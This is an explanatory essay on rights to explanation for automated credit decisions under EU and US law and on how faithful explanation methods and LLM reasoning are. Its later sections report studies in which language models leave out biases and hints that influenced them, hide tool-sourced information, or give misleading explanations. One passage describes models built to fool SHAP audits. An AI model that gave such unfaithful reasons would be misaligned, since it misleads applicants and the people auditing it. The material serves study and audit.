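The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether or not a company uses AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give her view and ask for a human to step in.

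Article 15(1)(h) also requires the company to give a person who asks "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to tell her what consequences to expect. Lawyers long disputed whether this gave her a right to have a particular decision explained, because the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding on its own.

Companies could also argue that they had not made an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and sells the results to lenders. After a lender refused OQ a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

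The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). Otherwise only the lender would have owed OQ an explanation, and it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender.

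The hypothetical bank can't avoid Article 22 just by having a loan officer sign each refusal. If its officers spend a minute on each of 1,000 recommended refusals and overturn three, a data protection authority could reasonably conclude that the model makes the decisions. If they examine the files properly and overturn 120, the bank has a much stronger case that the officers make them. The GDPR sets no threshold for how many refusals officers must overturn, and a low number might only mean that the model is good, so it also matters how much time and information the officers have.

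### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The CJEU settled the dispute about explanations on 27 February 2025 in *CK contre Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that trade secrets excused it from providing more than it already had. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h). The company still supplied nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough, so CK went back to court.

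The Viennese court had reason to doubt Dun & Bradstreet's account, because the score it gave CK indicated very good creditworthiness, yet its assessment for the phone company had led to a refusal. A court-appointed expert concluded that CK needed the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. To let her check these, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list the scores calculated by the same rule for other people in the six months before and after hers.

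The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of the result it reached in their case, because nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data the company used and how.

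Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the bank gave an applicant all 8 billion weights in its model, she still would not know whether her debts or her postcode had mattered. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank could investigate this without understanding the model's inner workings, by running it again with a lower debt or another postcode. Whether such tests reliably identify the reasons for a decision is a separate technical question.

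The CJEU also held that complexity doesn't release a company from its duty to explain. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) raises the question of what this means for black-box models, whose reasoning even their owners may not be able to follow. The judgment contains no exception for them, so a lender that can't explain such a model shouldn't let it make credit decisions on its own.

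A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant receives. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would endanger a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

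### The right to explanation in the AI Act

A bank whose loan officers genuinely make the decisions may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Its applicants could then struggle to claim an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), even if the model strongly influenced the officers. Article 86 of the AI Act fills much of this gap because it applies to decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even when a person has the final say.

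The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and recruitment. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the GDPR still governs fully automated refusals.

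Article 86 doesn't expressly require the deployer to explain why the system produced its output. If the bank's model recommends refusal but the loan officer refuses because he has found a forged payslip, the bank can explain the decision fully without knowing why the model recommended refusal. If the officer simply followed the model, the main elements of the decision are the factors behind the model's recommendation, and the bank can tell the applicant little unless it can identify them.

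An applicant probably can't use this right before December 2027. Article 86 is outside the sections of the Act that EU lawmakers delayed, but it depends on the high-risk classification in Article 6, which won't apply to the bank's system until then.

### What the loan officer must be able to interpret

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, and override it.

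Lawyers disagree about what "interpret" means here. On the narrow reading, the loan officer must know what a recommendation means and how far to trust it. The bank could meet this standard with a note beside each recommendation: "In tests, 12% of recommended refusals were wrong, and 25% of those for self-employed applicants. Check their accounts before deciding." A note saying only "Refuse, confidence 87%" would not meet even this standard if nobody had told the officer what the percentage measured.

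The broad reading would also require the reasons for each recommendation, for example that the model recommended refusal mainly because of a missed payment in March. The error rates would not be enough, because they describe the model's performance across many applicants.

Supporters of the broad reading point out that Article 14 expects the overseer to decide whether to disregard the output in a particular situation. An officer who knows that 12% of refusals are wrong, but not why the model rejected this applicant, can't easily tell whether this refusal is one of them. A deployer that isn't also the provider may also need the provider's help to give applicants the explanations that Article 86 requires.

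The wording of the Act favours the narrow reading. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, only "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, which suggests that a lawful system may lack this ability. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools "available" without requiring the provider to supply any. Article 86 would also be partly redundant if every system already had to explain each output to its user.

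The choice of reading matters less for the invented bank than for a company that buys a finished system, because the bank is both provider and deployer and can't blame a vendor for an explanation it is unable to give an applicant. Reasons for each recommendation would help the bank's officers only if those reasons were faithful. A fluent but false reason could make an officer less likely to notice a mistake.

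### What regulators and auditors can check

Regulators can obtain much more information than applicants can. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its work. Under the AI Act, authorities can also examine a high-risk system's technical documentation and logs and, in limited circumstances, demand its source code.

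They need this access because an applicant can rarely tell whether an explanation is true. The Viennese court's expert wanted a year of other people's scores to check this. If the bank tells an applicant it refused her because of her debts, an auditor can look for people with similar debts whom it approved. The auditor can also run the model on pairs of applications that differ only in postcode.

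An authority still needs the skill to use what it receives. In C-203/22 the Viennese court had to appoint an expert just to determine what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose, and the assessment in that case was probably far simpler than a language model. None of the EU provisions discussed here requires a company to give the authority a verified explanation of every decision, so the authority has to investigate the material and do much of the explaining itself.

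US bank examiners can also inspect a lender's records, but the more detailed US rules concern what the lender must tell the borrower.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whether a person, a scorecard or a language model made the decision. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either give specific reasons or say that the applicant can request them within 60 days. In the EU, an applicant usually has to know about the right to an explanation and ask for one.

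The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a main reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

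The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived there too briefly. An EU applicant would receive more under the approach suggested in C-203/22, because she could learn how much the factor would have to change for a different outcome.

The commentary describes two ways for a lender that uses a credit score to choose the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. In this invented scorecard, the pass mark is 60.

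| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | 8 | 20 | −12 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Length of residence | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Payment record | 25 | 18 | +7 |
| Total | 52 | 63 | −11 |

The lender would give her debts and her length of employment as the reasons. The second method uses the average for all applicants instead. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

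A fine-tuned chat model doesn't assign points to separate factors, so the bank would have no such table. It would need another way to identify the factors, and it couldn't simply use the reasons the model drafted, because those might not have affected the decision.

The notice becomes more complicated when a loan officer also reviews the application. If the applicant passes the automated stage and the officer then refuses her, the CFPB expects the reasons to come from the officer's review. If the automated result was inconclusive, the reasons must come from both stages. The bank therefore needs to record what each officer considered as well as what the model recommended.

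A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. The lender must still give the reasons for its own decision.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that using a complex algorithm to make credit decisions does not excuse a lender from giving reasons.

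The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explained how specific a lender's reasons must be. If an algorithm refused someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender treated her profession as a sign of her future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

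The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said it would issue guidance only when necessary and when this reduced the burden on companies, and that it was scaling back enforcement. The CFPB criticised much of the withdrawn guidance for going beyond the law, but raised no specific objection to these two circulars. It also described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn when the law firm updated it in April 2026.

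Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains sample refusal forms, also warns that ticking the closest listed reason is not enough if it isn't the factor the lender used. Lenders no longer have the bureau's detailed examples for AI, and they face less risk of federal enforcement.

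Since 21 July 2026, the CFPB's amended Regulation B has expressly excluded the "effects test", according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. If the bank's model relies on postcodes, a worse result for one ethnic group is therefore no longer enough to establish a breach of Regulation B. Refusal notices are not among the three main changes Cooley lists, and the bank must still tell an applicant if her postcode was a main reason for the refusal.

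### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before its main duties took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, drops many of the original's procedural duties, including impact assessments, as described in Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It focuses on telling people about automated decisions and on their rights when a decision goes against them.

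The law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, so a company can't avoid it just by having a person approve the result. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that an "adverse outcome" includes a decision that materially reduces a person's access to a service or gives them materially worse terms. A refused loan would fit this definition, and an approved loan at a higher interest rate might too.

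The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if Colorado's attorney general has completed the necessary rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Until the law takes effect, Colorado borrowers have to rely mainly on ECOA to find out why they were refused a loan.

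### Refusal notices from the bank

Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing an applicant for a car loan and drafts the reason "Your debts are too high for your income". Her debts are high, but tests show that the model approves the same application when only the postcode changes, and still recommends refusal when her debts are lower. The bank would need a different notice under each of the three main rules.

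| Rule | Would probably satisfy it | Would not satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), if the model decides | "Our automated system used your income, debts, payment record and postcode. Your postcode was the main reason for the refusal. With the same finances and a postcode in the next district, it would have approved the loan." | The model's weights and a description of every calculation |
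| AI Act, Article 86, if an officer decides | "Our AI system recommended refusal, mainly because of your postcode. A loan officer reviewed your file and followed the recommendation for that reason." | "We used AI to help assess your application. A member of staff made the final decision." |
| Regulation B | "Principal reason: location of your home (postcode)." | "Excessive obligations in relation to income." |

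The last notice fails because the applicant's debts did not lead to the refusal. It is the most tempting mistake because it gives a reason that appears on the CFPB's sample form and is true of her, and it closely resembles what the model drafted.

An accurate notice doesn't make the decision lawful. If the bank admits that it relied on the applicant's postcode, the admission could give her grounds for a discrimination claim in the EU, or prompt a US regulator to ask why the bank uses postcodes at all.

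### What the existing duties leave out

Much of an explainability requirement is already law for people who are refused a loan. The GDPR requires an explanation when the decision is automated, and Regulation B requires the lender to give reasons no matter how it made the decision. Neither requires the lender to use an inherently interpretable model or a particular explanation method. The lender may use an opaque model if it can still find and state the actual reasons.

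Coverage is much patchier outside lending. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it excludes medical software that is high-risk only because of product-safety law. A patient would have to rely on the GDPR, which may not help if a doctor makes the final decision. US federal law has no general requirement that employers give rejected applicants specific reasons, comparable to Regulation B's rule for lenders. Employers that rely on a credit or background report must give notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but the notice needn't explain how a hiring model evaluated the applicant.

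The US rules also focus on unfavourable decisions. If a model wrongly approves a borrower for a loan he can't repay, Regulation B doesn't require the lender to give him a statement of reasons, even though the error may harm him more than a refusal would.

The GDPR and Regulation B require true explanations, but their most important omission is that they don't expressly require a lender to test whether its explanations are faithful to the model, either before it starts using the model or after further fine-tuning. A method that identified the right reasons in March could miss them after the bank retrains its model in April, and refused applicants could not tell. In CK's case, the CJEU ruled more than five years after an Austrian court found that the company owed her a better explanation.

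## What can explanation methods tell us about a single decision?

The EU's Court of Justice suggested telling an applicant how different data would have changed the result. This is one of three widely used kinds of post hoc explanation. All three work by feeding altered applications to a model and recording how its output changes.

Explanation methods are easiest to follow on an ordinary credit model. Suppose it gives each applicant an approval score between 0 and 1, based on income and debts, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 0.45. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and debts of €14,000 scores 0.20.

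### Shapley values (SHAP)

SHAP starts from the average score of a comparison group, such as all recent applicants. It then takes the gap between that average and the applicant's score and divides it among her inputs. The rule for dividing the gap comes from game theory, where it is used to split a team's winnings among the players.

SHAP requires the score the model would give if it had only some of the inputs. The usual way to calculate this is to keep the known inputs at the applicant's values, fill in the rest with values from the comparison group, and average the resulting scores. For this applicant, the score is 0.50 with neither input known, 0.40 with only her income, 0.35 with only her debts, and 0.20 with both. An input's effect depends on the order in which the inputs are added, so SHAP averages the effect over every order.

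| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| Debts first | 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
| Average | −0.125 | −0.175 |

The two averages add up to −0.30, which is exactly the gap between 0.50 and 0.20. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness. For any number of inputs n, the value for input j is

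φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's score using only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible input orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. If the model has two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

US lenders already do something similar with scorecards. When a score is a simple sum of points, an input's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that input minus the comparison group's average. The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to use this difference to choose the reasons they give for denying credit. For more complex models, the calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have about a million possible combinations, so software usually works from a sample of them.

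### Local approximation (LIME)

LIME replaces the model with a straight line that holds only near the applicant. The software creates perhaps 1,000 slightly altered copies of her application, asks the model to score each one, and fits a linear regression to the results. For this applicant, it might find

score ≈ 0.20 + 0.02 × (extra income in €1,000s) − 0.03 × (extra debts in €1,000s)

According to the fitted line, €1,000 less debt goes with a score about 0.03 higher. The bank can measure how well the line fits by averaging the squared gaps between the line's predictions and the model's scores. The bank also has to choose how far the altered copies may differ from the original, and this choice can change the line.

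### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a similar application that would have led to a different decision. The software searches through possible changes and reports the smallest one it finds, for example: "If your debts had been just under €10,000 instead of €14,000, we would have approved the loan."

Someone must decide what "smallest" means, since there is no natural way to compare €4,000 less debt with €12,000 more income. An applicant may therefore have several counterfactuals, and a lender could choose the one that suits it best.

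### What each method leaves open

| Method | What it tells the applicant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How much each input moved her score away from the average | Whether her score would rise if an input changed |
| LIME | How small changes in each input would move her score | Whether larger changes would have the same effect |
| Counterfactual | One change that would have led to approval | What else counted against her |

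None of them can tell her whether the score was right, because that depends on whether she would have repaid the loan.

Counterfactual explanations also describe changes to an application form, which can differ from changes in a person's life. The counterfactual lowers the applicant's debts by €4,000 and changes nothing else. To pay off that much, she might have to sell the car she drives to work, and the bank might have retrained its model by the time she applied again. Some changes, such as moving to another postcode, would raise her score without making her more likely to repay.

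### Explanations that disagree

The methods can give different answers about the same person even when the software makes no mistake. If this applicant had exactly average debts, the SHAP value for her debts could be close to zero, while LIME could still show that a small change in them would move her score a lot. In the example, LIME and the counterfactual disagree. LIME's line predicts a score of only 0.32 if her debts fall by €4,000, which is still a refusal. The model would approve her, because its score jumps once debts fall below a third of income. LIME missed this jump because its altered copies were too similar to the original to reach that point.

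*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six post hoc explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the data scientists interviewed for the study, 84% had encountered the problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way of resolving it. Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, but a lender that may use any method can pick the one that gives the explanation it prefers.

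Retraining can change an explanation too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studied rankings of a model's most important inputs. In 68% of 77 public datasets, training the same kind of model again with a different random seed could reverse the order of two inputs. This happens when inputs are correlated, as income and debt-to-income ratio usually are. Such inputs carry much of the same information, so which one the model relies on depends on chance.

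Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking can avoid the problem completely. If one model relies more on the first of two inputs and an equally good model relies more on the second, any ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it calls the two inputs equal.

The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their SHAP values, which brought reversals below 1%. But the average describes a typical model, and an applicant wants to know about the one that refused her. If that model relied mostly on her income, knowing that 12 others would have relied on her debts doesn't help her. The theorem is also about rankings across all applicants, so it doesn't show how often the reasons for a single refusal would change.

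### The impossibility results

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a negative SHAP value for income does not always mean that a higher income would have helped, though many people read it that way. Suppose two models use only income, and both give our applicant 0.20 and have an average score of 0.50. Income then has the same SHAP value, −0.30, in both. If she earned €33,000 instead of €30,000, the first model would raise her score to 0.25 and the second would lower it to 0.15. The second model's average is still 0.50 because it gives higher scores to people with quite different incomes.

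The theorem covers every method that is complete in the sense above and also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input is credited with its own effect. For any such method, and any test that relies only on its output,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the test is meant to detect models in which a higher income would lower the score. Sensitivity is the chance that it detects such a model, and specificity is the chance that it clears a model in which a higher income would raise the score. The test can do no better than guessing. A coin flip, for example, would give 0.5 for both.

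This worst-case result assumes that the model could take a wide range of shapes, as a neural network can, and it does not hold for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, took 20 cases, and varied one input at a time to see how each network's output changed. SHAP was close to random guessing at telling whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the input mattered at all near that case. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

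Researchers studying the entry criteria for clinical trials have already made this mistake. They took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that a criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit, but under the theorem, even a value of zero does not establish that.

### Models built to mislead

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that any SHAP value can occur with any model behaviour near a given applicant. In principle, a dishonest lender could therefore keep a model's penalty for certain postcodes and bring the postcode's SHAP value to zero by changing how the model treats other people.

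SHAP and LIME can also give misleading explanations because they test a model on artificial applications, which may combine one person's income with another's debts. A model that can detect these combinations can treat them fairly while treating real applicants unfairly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list misleading explanations, inaccuracy and instability among the known limits of these techniques. An auditor who suspects deception should test realistic pairs of applications on the same version of the model that makes the decisions.

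### Whether the decision was wrong

An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs evidence that it was a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that common explanation methods can't supply that evidence, even when combined with sound common sense.

The argument is clearest for counterfactuals. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned €100 more. She reasonably objects that she should get the same decision as an otherwise identical applicant who earns €100 more. If she is right, the model is wrong about at least one of them, but its mistake may be approving the other applicant.

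The evidence from LIME is weaker still. Its output might suggest that asking for a larger loan would raise her chances, which makes little sense. If LIME's line fits well enough, this proves that the model's estimate is wrong for somebody similar to her, but not that any decision is wrong, since an estimate can be slightly off and still fall on the correct side of the threshold. Nearly every model makes some errors of this kind. The researchers proved a similar result for Anchors, a method that looks for rules under which the decision almost never changes. Their theorems do not cover SHAP, but the researchers argue that one variant would do even worse because it depends on the model's scores for people very different from the applicant.

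Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** If the bank trained 20 models in the same way and 14 refused the applicant while 6 approved her, then at least 30% of the models must be wrong about her, whichever answer is correct.
- **Wrong data.** The applicant shows that the bank recorded her income incorrectly, and the model approves her when the bank enters the right figure.
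- **Overruling evidence.** She produces a fact the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

The first approach, comparing decisions across repeated training runs, is unusually practical for a fine-tuned model. Repeated training with LoRA takes little compute, and repeated runs are known to differ. The approach assumes that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. A 14 to 6 split between the models is a reason to look at the applicant's file again, but it doesn't prove that she would repay.

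The Court of Justice's suggestion works less well when the data is wrong. If the bank has attached a stranger's missed payment to the applicant's file, a counterfactual about her debts will be accurate but won't lead her to the error. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also concludes that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in data or computation. A bank that wants its explanations to be useful should also send the applicant the data it used.

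### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of these methods can accept all these results and still find the methods useful for narrower purposes. SHAP correctly calculates what its formula defines, as Caraker and colleagues stress. The errors come when people treat the result as an answer to a different question. If SHAP assigns a high value to a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, for example, a developer can remove the watermark and check whether the model's diagnosis changes.

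Under international guidance for insurance supervisors, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, insurers could similarly be allowed to use complex AI, provided they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognise the tools' limits. Where the risk is high or the tools are too limited, the insurer could consider a simpler model.

A lender can also test whether its explanations are faithful to the model. For each of 200 refusals, it could replace the input that SHAP ranks first with a typical value, then restore it and do the same to a randomly chosen input. If the first change doesn't usually move the score much more than the second, the lender shouldn't put SHAP's reasons in its refusal letters.

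This test makes SHAP partly redundant, because the bank has to run the altered application anyway. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model many times. This seems the best approach for a single refusal. SHAP can suggest which inputs to change first, and the evidence is how the model's output changes in response.

### When the inputs are words

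The hypothetical bank's own model reads a loan file as text. It does not produce a separate approval score, but engineers can instead use the probability it assigns to "approve" as the next word, and then apply any of the three methods to the text.

Single words make poor inputs because deleting one can change a fact instead of removing it. Deleting "not" from "has not missed a payment", for example, reverses the meaning. Treating a whole entry, such as the payment record, as one input works better. Even then, some influences don't come from any one entry. An applicant's covering letter may be formal or clumsy throughout, and removing one sentence at a time will reveal little about whether its tone affected the decision.

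Unlike a scorecard, a language model can also be asked to explain itself. It may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or give reasons afterwards. Only reasoning written before the answer can have affected it.

### Influences that models leave out

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for a lender. The researchers asked seven models to approve or reject up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications and to give their reasoning. Another model suggested details that might affect the decision and, for each detail, wrote two versions of each application that differed only in that detail. The researchers counted a detail as a hidden bias if it clearly shifted approvals but the deciding model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

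| Detail that changed | Models with a hidden bias | Shift in approvals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, in favour of women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| More formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Race or ethnicity, in favour of minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Religion, in favour of minorities | 1 | 3.7 |

All seven models had at least one such bias. In one case, adding a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision even though the applicant's finances were the same. The model wrote in one version that the applicant's debts were too high for the income, and in the other that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed its decision.

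A loan officer would have seen only one of those explanations, and either would have looked reasonable. The researchers found the bias because they could compare the two.

The method makes errors. The model that judged whether a reason had been cited agreed with human readers 84% of the time, and some altered applications may have differed in more than the intended detail. But when Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method caught 85% of the biases, and it raised no false alarm when the model stated its bias openly. The seven models date from 2025 and nobody had fine-tuned them for lending, so the biases in a bank's own model may differ in size and direction.

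### How often models admit to a hint

Another common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. Three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

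A rough keyword count also suggests that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in about 28.6% of the answers they then gave the user. Young interprets this as suppression, but the answers may also omit the hint because they are much shorter than the reasoning. Either way, a refused applicant may not learn what influenced the decision, because the bank sends her only the answer.

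How often a model discloses an influence on its answer also depends on where the influence came from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models by giving them information about a user's preferences, for instance that he was politically conservative. The information came either in the user's own message or through a software tool that fetched his emails or notes. All 15 models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, were less likely to write that they were tailoring their answer when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

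A loan system that fetches credit reports works in much the same way, which is a reason for concern. But unlike political preferences, a credit report is something a lender's model is supposed to use, so there is less reason to expect the model to leave it unmentioned.

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found this, along with newer evidence that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Solving a hard equation requires intermediate steps, but a model can probably recommend refusing a loan from a short file without any. The bank therefore has less reason to trust the written reasoning for a loan refusal, where it would most like to rely on it.

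### Evidence that explanations carry information

Hints and hidden biases are designed to catch models out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether explanations are any use. One model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

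gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from explanations can be measured as the share of error they remove. If they raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

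Some explanations misled the models used to predict decisions. The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if it led all five predicting models to the wrong conclusion. This happened in 6.4% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 15.1% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

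These companies have since released newer models, which may have lower rates. At the rates measured here, 64 to 78 of every 1,000 explanations would be highly misleading, and some of the others would also be unfaithful. Even with the best models' explanations, nearly two thirds of the prediction errors remained. Mayne and colleagues make a good case that explanations help someone who is studying a model's general behaviour. But an applicant needs the reason for one refusal, and she can't tell whether the explanation she receives is misleading.

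When models in this study predicted a person's income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the two people differed in education, but no more common if they differed in sex or race. Models seem to have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, and the errors were not mainly attempts to hide prejudice. This is compatible with Arcuschin and colleagues' results, since a bias of two or three percentage points would hardly show up in a test of this kind.

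### How fine-tuning affects faithfulness

There is less evidence about fine-tuned models, and it is mixed. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about medicine, mathematics and everyday situations. They then cut the models' reasoning short, reworded it or replaced parts of it with dots. If the answer stayed the same when most of the reasoning was missing, the reasoning had probably not produced it. By these tests, fine-tuning made the reasoning less faithful on average across the four datasets, and the effect was larger in smaller models.

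Except in mathematics, the training examples contained answers without reasoning. Such training plausibly teaches a model to reach its answer directly, so that any reasoning it writes has little or no effect on the answer. The models are old, and the study tested only whether reasoning affects an answer, which is one part of faithfulness.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with random tastes in one kind of purchase. One character might care a great deal about a flat's ceiling height and very little about noise. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character without stating the tastes. When they asked the model how much each feature mattered to its choices, its answers correlated with how much each one actually influenced them (r = 0.54). The original model's answers hardly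 did (r = 0.10), so the fine-tuned model was not just guessing what people usually like. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74.

A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation, and a correlation of 0.74 for about 55%. Still, the experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can give a model both a new way of making decisions and some ability to describe it.

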